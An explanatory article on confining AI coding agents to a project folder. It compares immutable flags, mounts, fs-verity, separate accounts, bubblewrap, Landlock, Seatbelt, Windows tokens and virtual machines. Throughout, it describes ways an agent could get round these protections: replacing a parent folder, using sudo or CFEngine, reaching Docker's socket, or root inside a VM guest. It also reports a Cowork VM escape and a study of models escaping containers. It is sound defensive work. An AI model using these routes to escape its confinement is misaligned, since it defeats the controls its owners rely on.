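Removing CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE from a root process isn't enough to protect an immutable file. CAP_SYS_MODULE lets a process load code into the kernel, and CAP_SYS_RAWIO lets it open the kernel's memory. A root process that can write to the raw disk can change the file without clearing the immutable flag.

### Read-only mounts

A read-only mount makes the kernel block changes to everything reached through one part of the folder tree. It restricts a path, whereas the immutable flag restricts the file itself. Replacing a parent folder can get around the flag, but the kernel blocks that replacement inside a read-only mount. If the same file is also reachable through a second, writable mount, the read-only restriction doesn't apply there, but the flag still does.

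Immutable flags and read-only mounts also reinforce each other. The kernel checks that the mount is writable before it changes any flag, so even a process with CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE cannot clear a flag through a read-only mount. The process would first have to make the mount writable, which requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN. That capability covers so many operations that the Linux manual page suggests calling it "the new root". On NetBSD at securelevel 2, root can make a writable mount read-only but cannot reverse the change.

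### Detecting a change afterwards

Integrity checks let a program recognise a changed file when reading it. They use a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that in practice is different for any other contents. Debian's *fsverity.rst* describes fs-verity, an integrity check built into some Linux filesystems. The kernel divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It packs those hashes into blocks and hashes them in turn, repeating until one block is left. The hash of that block, called the root hash, depends on every byte of the file.

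With SHA-256, a common hash function, each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 of them fit in a block. A 4 MiB file has 1,024 blocks. Their hashes fill eight blocks, and the hashes of those eight fit in one more. To verify a block of the file, the kernel hashes that block and at most two blocks of the tree, so it can check data each time it loads from the disk without rereading the whole file. If the data does not match, the read fails.

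Turning on fs-verity also makes the contents permanently read-only, and chattr cannot reverse it. The kernel refuses to turn it on while any process has the file open for writing, which avoids the old problem with the immutable flag. But anyone who could delete or rename the file before can still do so. Dana's agent could not edit a limits.json protected this way, but it could replace it with an ordinary file.

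For this reason, fs-verity alone detects only accidental corruption. To catch a deliberate replacement, the program that reads limits.json has to compare the file's hash with one it trusts. It often does this by checking a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. The file can then sit in a folder the agent controls, and Dana can update it by signing the new version. She must keep the signing key and the checking program out of the agent's reach.

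FreeBSD's manual page says that locking most of the system's files is "probably counterproductive", because intruders often reveal themselves by what they change, and locking the files removes that chance to detect them. It recommends comparing files with known hashes at least once a day, from a separate machine with restricted access. The argument against locking is weaker for an agent than for a human intruder, because an agent's refused write normally appears in the tool output, where the harness can log it. The log helps only if someone reads it and the agent cannot edit it.

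### Copies on another machine

Data in write-once storage can't be changed or deleted after it is written, either for a fixed period or permanently. Another LWN reader, janfrode (2019), gave the example of IBM's Spectrum Scale in *Implementing fully immutable files*. Its administrators can lock files for a set time, and nobody can lift the lock early except by deleting the whole filesystem or the section that contains the files.

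On a separate machine, such storage no longer depends on the kernel the agent runs on. Root on Dana's laptop can only send requests, which the storage machine can refuse. FreeBSD's page similarly recommends sending logs to another machine, because intruders try to cover their tracks and investigators need the records.

The lock protects only the copy, so programs on the laptop still read the local limits.json, even if it has been changed. A remote log is reliable until someone gains control of its source. A process with enough control over the logging program can stop it or feed it false entries, but can't alter entries that have already arrived. If the agent can read a file containing the storage service's administrator password, it can use that password.

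### Which protection holds against whom

The table compares these protections for four positions the agent might be in. In every row except the second, Dana owns limits.json and its folder, which has mode 755. In the second row, root owns the file and every folder on its path. The container in the last column shares the file with the host machine. The container's root user has the same user ID as root on the host and keeps CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE and CAP_FOWNER, which bypass the usual checks on permissions and ownership. This user lacks CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE and CAP_SYS_ADMIN, cannot reach the raw disk and cannot load code into the kernel.

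| Protection | Dana's account, the file's owner | Another ordinary user | Root on the machine | Root in the container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only bit | Fails: the owner can change the mode | Holds: it can change neither the mode nor the folder | Fails: root bypasses the bits | Fails: it still has CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE |
| Root ownership | Holds: Dana no longer owns the file or folders | Holds: same reason | Fails: root is the owner | Fails: it has the owner's user ID |
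| Immutable flag | Holds for the file, but Dana can replace a parent folder she controls | Holds: it has no capability and cannot write to the folders | Fails: root can clear the flag | Holds for the file: it cannot clear the flag, but it can replace an unprotected parent folder |
| Read-only mount | Holds, unless a writable mount leads to the same file | Holds: it cannot change the mount | Fails: root can make the mount writable | Holds, if no writable mount of the file is visible inside |
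| Remote write-once copy | Holds for the copy: the account has no authority there | Holds for the copy: same reason | Holds for the copy, unless the machine stores the service's administrator password | Holds for the copy, unless that password is in the container |

In every cell marked "fails", the agent already has the power to remove or bypass the protection: ownership for the read-only bit, CAP_LINUX_IMMUTABLE for the immutable flag, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN for the mount. In general, a protection holds only if the power to remove it is outside the agent's authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advise tracing who can change a permission, and this rule applies their advice to locks. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, as the example of the replaced parent folder shows.

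The agent's authority includes the privileges its processes can obtain as well as those they start with. If Dana's laptop lets her use sudo without a password, an agent running as Dana belongs in the root column. An agent may also be able to use another program's privileges. CFEngine, a tool that keeps the settings of many machines in a prescribed state, used to fail on immutable files. In *Show notes*, Nick Anderson (2025) announced that version 3.27.0 would be able to remove the immutable flag, make its change and set the flag again. An agent that can edit CFEngine's instructions could then get a locked file changed without holding any capability itself.

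### Uses and costs

The immutable flag protects files from accidental changes by an agent with root's full powers, but the agent can remove the flag with one command, just as a file's owner can remove the read-only bit. The Linux kernel itself uses the flag to prevent accidents. Some computers have faulty firmware that can't start the machine after someone deletes certain stored variables. Linux presents these variables as files and marks the non-standard ones immutable. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *efivarfs* page, this doesn't prevent people from deleting the variables, but it prevents them from causing this failure by accident.

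Bulk operations are a common source of such accidents. Unpacking an archive over an existing folder normally replaces even read-only files, because the program deletes the old ones first. If a file is immutable, the deletion fails. wahern (2019), in *Implementing fully immutable files*, called this a fail-safe, which leaves some cleaning up to do, but less than losing a critical file would. Immutability gives the same protection when an agent runs a clean-up command on the wrong files.

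The flag works best on files that rarely change. CFEngine's users suggested setting it on the file that lists a machine's name servers and on its record of remote machines' identities. If a file changes often, somebody has to remove the flag before each update and restore it afterwards. Software updates fail if they try to replace a locked file, and upgrading is much harder at a raised securelevel, according to FreeBSD's page. Append-only logs cause a similar problem, because programs that archive old logs usually rename or delete them.

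People also forget that they have set a flag. The usual file listing shows the nine permission bits but not the flags, so an administrator can see a file that looks writable, try to change it as root and get an unexplained refusal. *Implementing fully immutable files*, the LWN article, notes that fewer users know about these flags than about permission bits. Alibaba's filesystem test has a clean-up step that removes both flags if someone interrupts the test, so that no locked files are left behind. Some CFEngine users look for forgotten flags by listing their immutable files and comparing them with the updates that failed.

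## How does a sandbox confine an agent to one folder?

A sandbox blocks an agent's writes everywhere except in listed locations, such as /home/dana/project. This confines the agent better than locking files one at a time, which would require Dana to think of every file on her laptop that the agent must not change.

### A separate account for the agent

The oldest method needs only the permission bits. Dana creates a second user account, named agent, and runs the harness under it. The agent's account doesn't own her files, so it has only the access their permission bits give to the group or to everybody else, and it can't restore write permission on limits.json. It also can't read the environment variables of her other programs, which agents running under a shared account could do in Li and colleagues' experiments. To let the agent work on the project, Dana puts both accounts in one group,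 gives the project folder to that group and turns on the group's write bit.

The strength of this protection depends on permissions elsewhere on the laptop. The agent can still read any file that everyone may read, replace files in any folder the group may write to, and use the network. Setting up the account requires administrator rights. Each new file belongs to the account that created it, so Dana may be unable to edit a file the agent wrote unless the agent's account gives the group write access.

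Microsoft is bringing the method to Windows. Its *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a separate standard account for agents in the preview of Copilot Actions, an assistant that operates a user's apps. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the feature is off until an administrator turns it on, and then applies to every user of the machine. Each agent has its own account and works in its own Windows session, with a desktop separate from the user's.

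At first, turning the setting on gave agents read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. In later preview builds, Windows asks for consent, and the user can set each agent to "always", "every time" or "never". The choice still covers all six folders, which for many people hold nearly everything they would mind losing. Agent accounts can also open any folder that all authenticated users can open. These limits help keep an agent out of system files and other people's files, but access to six folders is far too broad for an agent that needs only one project folder.

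### Building the sandbox on Linux

Codex on Linux confines the agent's commands without a second account. It uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system. Processes in a mount namespace have their own arrangement of the folder tree. In a user namespace, an ordinary process can hold capabilities that apply only inside that namespace. Together, the two kinds of namespace let a program rearrange the folder tree for its child processes without root's powers.

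OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a component of the openai/codex repository, leaves most of this work to a program named bubblewrap. When Dana's agent runs a command in /home/dana/project, the sandbox takes shape like this:

1. Bubblewrap bind-mounts the whole filesystem read-only at its usual place. Every path still works, so compilers and libraries load normally, but the kernel refuses changes to the files.
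2. It bind-mounts /home/dana/project over itself, this time writable. Writes there reach the real files, since a bind mount makes no copy.
3. It makes .git and .codex inside the project read-only again. These folders hold the version-control data and Codex's settings, and programs outside the sandbox act on their contents.
4. It puts the command in its own process namespace, where processes outside are invisible, and in a network namespace with no outside connection. It also mounts a fresh /proc, the folder in which Linux presents information about running processes.
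5. Codex's helper sets a kernel attribute called no_new_privs, which stops the command from gaining privileges through programs such as sudo.
6. The helper installs a seccomp filter that blocks network system calls, and then runs the command.

Codex uses mounts to restrict files and seccomp to restrict the network because a seccomp filter receives only the number of the system call and the raw values of its arguments. A file path arrives as a memory address, and the filter cannot read the text stored there, so it can't distinguish /home/dana/project from /etc. The type of network connection a program requests is a plain number, which the filter can check. The filter overlaps with the network namespace, either by design or as a holdover from an earlier version. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex relied on seccomp to block the network in November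 2025.

An agent could try to undo all this by creating another user namespace, in which it would hold every capability, and remounting the filesystem as writable. The kernel prevents this by locking the read-only setting of mounts when they pass from a more privileged namespace to a less privileged one.

The third step had a gap until March 2026. Codex protected an existing .codex folder, but if the project had none, a command in the sandbox could create the folder and put a settings file in it. This first write didn't need the approval that later changes did. OpenAI fixed this by protecting the path even when nothing is there. On Linux, bubblewrap now mounts /dev/null, an empty device, over the first missing part of the path, so the command can't create the folder.

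For a policy that limits reading, OpenAI instead has bubblewrap start with an empty filesystem and add chosen folders read-only, along with the system folders most programs need.

User namespaces carry their own risk because they let ordinary accounts reach parts of the kernel that otherwise only root can use. By default, Ubuntu 24.04 uses AppArmor, a mandatory access control system, to stop bubblewrap from creating them. OpenAI's *Sandbox* advises users to load an AppArmor profile that exempts bubblewrap rather than lift the restriction for every program. Loading the profile exposes a little more of the kernel but lets Dana confine the agent's commands, which is worthwhile if she intends to run many of them unattended.

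### Landlock rules cannot be taken back

Landlock lets a program restrict itself without an administrator, a namespace or a rearranged folder tree. Codex used it for file access on Linux before moving to bubblewrap in version 0.115, and keeps it as a fallback. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, part of the kernel's documentation, explains the procedure:

- The program lists the kinds of action it wants to control, such as writing to a file or removing a folder. Landlock will forbid all of these by default.
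- It adds rules, each of which allows some actions in one folder and everything beneath it.
- It sets no_new_privs, which Landlock requires of ordinary processes.
- It asks the kernel to apply the rules to the program itself.

From then on, the rules also apply to every process that the program starts, and nothing can remove them. A harness can start a child process that restricts itself before running the model's command. The harness keeps its own access, but the command cannot regain the access that the child process gave up.

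A restricted process can add another set of rules, known as a layer. Within one layer, Landlock allows an action if at least one rule along the file's path allows it. Every layer must allow the action, and so must every other access control in the kernel. For a write by a process with *n* layers:

write succeeds = permission bits allow it AND mount allows it AND layer 1 allows it AND … AND layer *n* allows it

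Adding Landlock rules can remove access but never grant it. An agent can therefore add any rules it likes, even one that allows everything, without gaining access. This is an unusually strong guarantee for a part of the environment that the agent can change.

Landlock is awkward, however, for a policy such as "everything in the project except .git". A rule that allows writing in the project also allows it in .git, and no other rule in the same layer can take that access away. A second layer would have to list every permitted folder except .git, and would leave out folders created later. This probably explains much of Codex's move to bubblewrap. According to OpenAI's README, policies with nested exceptions of this kind stay on bubblewrap so that the exceptions still apply.

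### A worked example with three paths

When Codex's own rules overlap, the rule for the more specific path applies. In OpenAI's example, /repo is writable, /repo/a is denied and /repo/a/b is writable. Codex orders the mounts by how specific their paths are, so /repo/a/b stays writable even though the rest of /repo/a is denied.

Suppose the agent's shell starts a test program in this sandbox, and the program uses Landlock to limit its own writes to /repo/a/b. Dana owns all the files, and their permission bits allow her to write to them.

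| File | Permission bits | Codex's mounts | Test program's Landlock layer | Can the shell write to it? | Can the test program write to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /repo/main.py | allow | allow, by the rule for /repo | refuses | yes | no |
| /repo/a/notes.txt | allow | refuse, by the rule for /repo/a | refuses | no | no |
| /repo/a/b/out.txt | allow | allow, by the rule for /repo/a/b | allows | yes | yes |

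If the test program had allowed itself to write anywhere in /repo, it could write to main.py but still not to notes.txt, because the mounts would block it. If Dana made root the owner of out.txt and set its mode to 644, neither program could write to it any longer, whatever the mounts and Landlock allowed. A narrow rule can reopen a folder that a broader rule in Codex's own policy closed, because Codex controls how those rules combine, but it can't reopen anything that another mechanism has closed.

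### What Landlock leaves out

Landlock does not apply to files that a process opened before it restricted itself, so a harness must avoid passing open files to the command. Salaün also lists actions that Landlock cannot yet restrict, including changing a file's mode, owner or timestamps. A process confined by Landlock alone could not write to Dana's photographs, but it could change their mode, since it runs as their owner. The read-only mount in Codex's default sandbox prevents that change.

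Landlock covers renaming better, because it refuses any move that would give a process more access rights to a file than it had before. Without this rule, a process could move a file from a folder where it may only read to one where it may write, and then edit it. Landlock also stops a restricted process from using the kernel's debugging interface to control an unrestricted one, which matters when both run under Dana's account.

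Programs that were already running when the sandbox started don't inherit its restrictions. A sandboxed command may be able to get one of them to act on its behalf, usually through a Unix socket, a local connection between programs. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, in effect gives access to the whole host system. Landlock has been able to restrict connections to such sockets since version 9 of its interface. On Linux, Claude Code blocks them only if the user has installed an optional seccomp filter.

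### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt applies a written policy to a process and its children. On a Mac, Codex runs each command through Apple's sandbox-exec program with a policy that matches the user's chosen sandbox mode, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The policy lists paths without changing the folder tree, so it can block a path where nothing exists yet, and Codex's fix for the missing .codex folder on macOS was to deny writes to the folder's own path as well as to its contents.

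Willison noted that sandbox-exec is part of the operating system but "grossly under-documented". This is a weakness by Anderson's standard, because the lack of documentation makes it harder for outsiders to verify what a policy covers.

### Restricted tokens on Windows

Codex had no sandbox on Windows in September 2025, when the engineer David Wiesen joined its team. Users could either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why three existing Windows features did not fit:

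- AppContainer isolates apps that know in advance what they will need. A coding agent may call on almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine. It would have kept Codex away from the user's real files and tools, and the Home editions of Windows don't include it.
- Integrity levels prevent less trusted processes from changing more trusted files. Marking the project as low-trust would have opened it to every low-trust process on the machine.

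OpenAI built its own sandbox on tokens, the objects in which Windows records a process's identity and privileges. If a process has a write-restricted token, Windows allows a write only when both the user and at least one identity on a separate list attached to the token have access. Codex creates an artificial identity for that list and lets it write to the workspace but not to .git, .codex or .agents. The list also contains the identity Everyone, so the process can still write to any folder that Windows leaves writable to everyone, provided the user has access too.

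The first version had no comparable limit on the network. It used environment variables to send programs' traffic to a dead address, but any program that ignored those variables could connect normally. Wiesen wanted Windows Firewall to block the traffic, but the firewall could not match a rule to the artificial identity, so OpenAI returned to separate accounts. Codex now creates two local users and runs the restricted commands under them. The firewall blocks one of the two. Installation now requires administrator rights and extra work to give the new accounts read access to folders that Dana's account could already read.

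Microsoft (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a Windows feature meant for agents, to developers at its Build conference, and made it generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October 2026. According to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), MXC sets which files, apps and networks an agent can reach, and the operating system enforces the rules. Enforcement mode blocks forbidden actions, learning mode blocks and records them, and permissive mode only records them, so it does not confine the agent.

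Codex and GitHub Copilot already support MXC, and JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reports that Anthropic's products will too. The October release left out controls that separate an agent's activity from an employee's. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* reports that Microsoft introduced them at a later conference, with support for agent identities and policies that Windows applies on each device.

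### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, but they set different limits. The table lists their defaults for local work when the sandbox is on.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who turns it on | the user, by command or in the settings | Codex, in its default permissions mode |
| Writable | the working folder | the workspace and temporary folders such as /tmp |
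| Read-only inside the writable area | Claude Code's settings files | .git, .agents and .codex |
| Readable | nearly the whole computer | nearly the whole computer |
| Network | no site until the user approves it | off until the user approves or enables it |
| Tools the sandbox covers | shell commands and everything they start | shell commands and built-in file operations |
| If the sandbox cannot start | warns and runs commands without it | tries a bundled copy of bubblewrap; if that fails too, commands fail |

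Both products let the agent read far more than one folder, because programs need libraries and settings from all over the machine. Claude Code can read the usual locations of cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other machines, unless Dana adds those locations to a list of forbidden paths. Commands in its sandbox also inherit the harness's environment variables, including any passwords, though a setting can remove the credentials for Anthropic and cloud providers.

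Since the agent can read so much, the network limit matters as much as the file limit. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that neither works alone. An agent with an open network could send the SSH keys to an attacker, and one that could write anywhere could alter the system to regain network access. Claude Code sends permitted traffic through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. The proxy relies on the site name the sandboxed program supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that a program might therefore reach unlisted sites, and that allowing a broad site such as github.com already makes it possible to send data out.

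Claude Code's file-editing tools run outside its sandbox, and the harness checks them against its permission rules instead. Gemini CLI had the reverse problem in Li and colleagues' experiments, where a path check covered the file tool but the shell bypassed it. Claude Code's arrangement is safer because the sandbox confines the shell, which can run arbitrary programs, while the file tools can do only what their code allows. But if the harness's check fails, there is no second barrier in the kernel. Anthropic publishes the sandbox software separately, so a user who wants that barrier can run the whole Claude Code process inside it.

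Recording a commit, a saved version of the project, requires writing to the .git folder. Codex protects that folder, so an agent needs approval to commit. Claude Code's sandbox is more selective when the agent works in a linked worktree, a second working copy that shares the main project's .git folder. It allows writes to the shared folder so that commits succeed, but blocks changes to the folder's hooks and configuration.

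### Fewer permission prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Most of the remaining prompts would concern something outside the sandbox, and these deserve more attention than a request to rerun tests.

The figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the product and gives no sample size or method. It measures interruptions rather than accidents. Anthropic calls the reduction safe, but that follows only if the sandbox boundary is in the right place. A command that deletes the wrong files inside the project now runs without a prompt. Still, sandboxing almost certainly reduces interruptions, because Claude Code's auto-allow mode runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, and most of a coding agent's work is ordinary work in one folder.

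Some commands can't run in the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may ask to run it again outside, and Dana can approve or refuse. Codex also asks before it leaves the sandbox. These requests bring back the weakness of human approval in cases where the sandbox would otherwise have stopped the command. Claude Code has a strict setting that removes this option, but commands on its exclusion list still always run outside the sandbox. Docker is likely to be on that list because it doesn't work in the sandbox.

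### When the sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, meaning that commands still run when the sandbox is unavailable. If bubblewrap is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code prints a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. The permission rules still apply, so a user at the keyboard can fall back on prompts. In an unattended session with the prompts switched off, only the warning remains, and nobody is there to read it. The failIfUnavailable setting makes the sandbox fail closed, so Claude Code refuses to start without it.

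Codex usually refuses to run a command it can't sandbox. If bubblewrap is missing, Codex gives a warning and tries its bundled copy, which still needs user namespaces. The first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, can't create them, so commands there used to fail with an obscure error. In April 2026, OpenAI made them fail early with a clear one. That month, it also made Codex refuse to run a command when Windows can't enforce a rule against reading certain files, instead of silently running it unsandboxed.

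Failing open can be reasonable for other software. Salaün recommends that programs use whatever Landlock features the kernel supports, and the sample code in the documentation returns without an error if there are none. An image viewer that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs is no worse off on an old kernel than it was before Landlock existed. But if an agent's owner has turned off the prompts because there was a sandbox, running without the sandbox leaves her less protected than she was with the prompts on.

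Failing closed also has a drawback, because a refusal in the middle of a job tempts people to switch the sandbox off for good. Switching it off is sometimes the right choice. If Codex is running inside a Docker container that blocks the features it needs, OpenAI advises users to turn off Codex's own sandbox and rely on the container for isolation. The container is then the only boundary, and a malicious project could send out anything inside it, including Codex's credentials.

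In an organisation, an administrator can make this decision instead of the user. OpenAI's configuration for its own staff permits only Codex's read-only and workspace-write modes, so staff cannot select full access. Claude Code lets administrators require the sandbox and stop commands from running without it if it fails, and developers cannot override either setting. However, Claude Code merges the administrator's list of commands excluded from the sandbox with the developer's, and administrators cannot prevent this. A developer can therefore still add a command that runs outside the sandbox, even when the sandbox is required.

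## When is a separate virtual machine worth its cost?

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code run commands on the same kernel as the rest of the user's computer, so a serious flaw in that kernel could expose every file the user owns. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs the VM (the guest) and uses features of the processor to separate it from the real computer (the host). Dana could run her agent in a guest that contains nothing of hers except the project. The guest would take some time to start and be somewhat less convenient, and it would hide the agent's activity from security software on the laptop.

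### What the agent shares with the host

A process sandbox such as bubblewrap runs the agent's commands on the host's kernel and restricts what they can do, usually with the host's files still visible. A container uses the same kernel features but has its own folder tree, built from a prepared image, so the host's files are absent unless somebody mounts them. The container's processes still send their system calls to the host's kernel.

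gVisor adds a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a few calls to the host's kernel, so most flaws in the host's kernel are out of the agent's reach. In a VM, the guest's own kernel handles the calls, and an agent that takes over this kernel has gained control of the guest only. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* treats these as different kinds of boundary, and not as stronger and weaker versions of one.

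| Isolation | What handles the agent's system calls | What must fail before the agent reaches files nobody gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | the host's kernel | the sandbox's policy or the host's kernel |
| Container | the host's kernel | the container's configuration, the software that runs it, or the host's kernel |
| gVisor | a substitute kernel running as a program | gVisor, and then the limits the host's kernel puts on gVisor |
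| Virtual machine | the guest's kernel | the hypervisor, or a host program that serves the guest |

Prasakis (2026) accepts in *SideKernel* that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs, which are VMs with a minimal kernel. He thinks the comparison with macOS's Seatbelt is harder because it depends on the attack, and he leaves it to a separate study.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models reliably escaped containers with known misconfigurations but failed at the hardest scenarios, such as those involving kernel flaws. Within two months, Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget, had solved every scenario at least once. Every container tested had a known weakness, so a patched and correctly configured one may still prevent escape. The tests did not cover escapes from virtual machines.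 The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice the paper cites, recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it.

### How Anthropic chose between them

In May 2026, Anthropic described a different boundary for each of three products. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container mainly protects Anthropic's systems, and protects customers from one another. The tradeoff is that the agent's filesystem lasts only for the session and the agent cannot reach files on the user's computer.

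Claude Code needs those files, so it runs on the user's machine with an optional process sandbox and asks the user about exceptions. Anthropic relies on developers being able to read a shell command. Most users of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, can't be expected to do that, so its first version ran in a full VM, using the virtualisation software built into macOS or Windows.

Anthropic's rule is to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. The rule is sensible, but supervision also requires attention. Developers get approval fatigue too, and a developer who no longer reads the prompts needs strong isolation as much as an office worker does.

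A VM also starts with none of Dana's files, so she lists what to share with the agent, whereas with Claude Code's process sandbox she has to list what to hide. Cowork's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and never enter the VM. This separation probably helps Dana more than the second kernel does, because it protects her even if nobody ever finds a kernel flaw.

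Felix, an Anthropic engineer who works on Cowork, gave another reason for using a virtual machine in an online discussion. He said Claude can set up a computer as it likes if the computer isn't the user's own. Codex's default sandbox prevents an agent from installing system software. In a virtual machine, the agent can install anything, and Dana can delete the machine afterwards.

### The folders a guest can reach

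An agent in an empty VM can't work on Dana's project, so she has to mount the project folder in the guest. When a program there changes a file in the folder, the guest's kernel passes the request to a file-sharing service on the host, which changes the real file. The VM therefore protects only the files Dana has not mounted, such as her photographs. The agent can still delete the project as easily as if it ran directly on the laptop. Anthropic gives the same warning about every isolation method that mounts the project folder with write access.

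Cowork has three mount modes for limiting this damage:

- Read-only suits reference material, which the agent can consult but not change.
- Read-write lets the agent create, change and delete files.
- Read-write without deletion keeps the agent from removing files. It protects their contents less well, since a program that may write to a file can normally overwrite what was in it.

In a version of the desktop app for third-party platforms, an administrator can also restrict which folders users may attach. Anthropic's example allows full access to a personal work folder and read-only access to a shared reference folder. Anthropic advises against listing a whole home folder, even as read-only, because the agent could still read the SSH keys there. The app follows symbolic links before it checks a path, so a link inside a permitted folder cannot lead outside it.

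Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, mounts the workspace writable by default, so changes appear on the host at once. In clone mode, it mounts the host's repository read-only, which protects the original project from changes. Docker warns that in the default mode, if a workspace file has a second name elsewhere on the disk (a hard link), changing it through the workspace also changes what appears under the other name. This happens because the sandbox checks only the path, and both names lead to the same file.

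### If the agent becomes root in the guest

Root in a VM has authority only over the guest, whereas root in a container may count as the host's root when it opens a shared file. Guest root can clear every immutable flag on the guest's own disk and load code into the guest's kernel, but it has no such power over the host's kernel. It can therefore lift restrictions that only the guest's kernel enforces, so the host itself must refuse writes to a shared folder to keep it read-only.

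Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM. Two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent became root. These are probably the hypervisor and the virtual socket, a communication channel between guest and host, because Anthropic says both protect the mounted workspace. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept simple because it relies mainly on the outer two. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the VM filters network traffic, restricts system calls and separates the users of different sessions. An agent with root in the guest could presumably switch such protections off.

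Anthropic wrote in May that only the chosen workspace and Claude's settings folder on the host were visible to the guest. In July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers at the firm Accomplish AI found that a writable mount exposed the whole host filesystem to guest root, and they used it to reach files far outside the connected folder. The guest's own access rules protected the mount, and they failed along with the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor did not fail. Anthropic issued no direct fix, but the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. Anyone still running such a VM locally can fix the problem by making the host share only the folders the agent needs.

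### Why part of the agent moved back out

The agent loop is the part of the harness that calls the model and passes on its tool calls. In Cowork's first version, this loop ran inside the virtual machine (VM) with everything else. No program outside the VM could grant an exception, whereas Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. But Cowork was unusable whenever the VM failed to start.

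Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left shell commands and the model's own code in the guest. If the VM fails, Claude can still answer and help find the fault. The file and web tools keep working, but shell commands fail with an error that the workspace is unavailable. Blocking commands this way is safer than Claude Code's default, which is to run them unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start.

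Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. These are programs on the user's machine that give an agent extra tools through a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the VM they were hard to audit and tended to break when the VM was updated, and some needed to connect to databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators can disable them.

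The VM still confines the code that the agent runs, which is why Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal effect on security. But the file tools now work directly on the host, where a permission check in the application limits them to connected folders. A flaw in this check could expose other files even if the hypervisor works correctly.

By October 2026, new Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, and only existing desktop deployments could still run them locally. Each cloud session has its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox filters network traffic, so an agent that became root inside the sandbox could not reconfigure the proxy. The agent requests local files through the desktop app, which opens only connected folders. The agent's code therefore runs on a separate computer from the user's laptop, but the files the agent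 opens now pass through Anthropic's servers.

### Start-up time and speed

Coding agents run many short commands, sometimes dozens a minute. If each command gets a fresh environment, the time to create one adds up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a process sandbox for this kind of work. The kernel enforces fixed rules through Landlock and seccomp, and a supervising program handles only the decisions that depend on events at run time. The paper compares the sandbox's start-up time with rough figures for other tools. The last column multiplies each figure by 40 to give the total for an agent that runs 40 commands in a minute, each in a fresh environment.

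| Tool | Kind of isolation | Start-up time | Total for 40 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | process sandbox | about 6 ms | 0.24 s |
| bubblewrap or Firejail | process sandbox | about 30 ms | 1.2 s |
| Firecracker | microVM | about 100 ms | 4 s |
| gVisor | substitute kernel | about 200 ms | 8 s |
| Docker without root | container | about 300 ms | 12 s |

Sandlock is the only one of these tools that Wang and Zheng timed themselves. They also timed Docker in its usual form, which runs with root's powers. Sandlock added about 5 ms to a trivial command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock. The other figures are approximate, but they suggest that a separate kernel need not be slow to start, since the microVM's figure is lower than the container's.

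The total also depends on how often the environment starts. Anthropic's desktop sandbox can stay running between sessions, so a user doesn't wait for a new VM at every command. But one command can then leave behind a file or a background program that affects the next, as on an ordinary computer.

To measure speed after start-up, Wang and Zheng ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory. Redis handled about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of the unrestricted speed. When Sandlock's supervisor had to check each small network message, the round trip slowed from 20 to 55 microseconds, which is negligible beside a call to a language model. Sandlock's own developers ran these tests on one laptop and did not include a VM, so the results give no estimate of how fast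 a database or compiler would run in one.

Sandlock has low overhead because it shares the host's kernel, but Wang and Zheng do not intend it to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. They write that a microVM "remains the right answer" when users who don't trust each other run hostile code on one machine.

### What stops working inside

A process sandbox lets an agent use the tools already on the user's machine. Wang and Zheng ran unmodified copies of Python, Node.js, make and the test program pytest under Sandlock after granting access to the temporary folders those tools use. A VM has its own operating system, so the user's tools and settings have to be installed again, and some can't be. On a Mac, the guest usually runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test a native Mac app.

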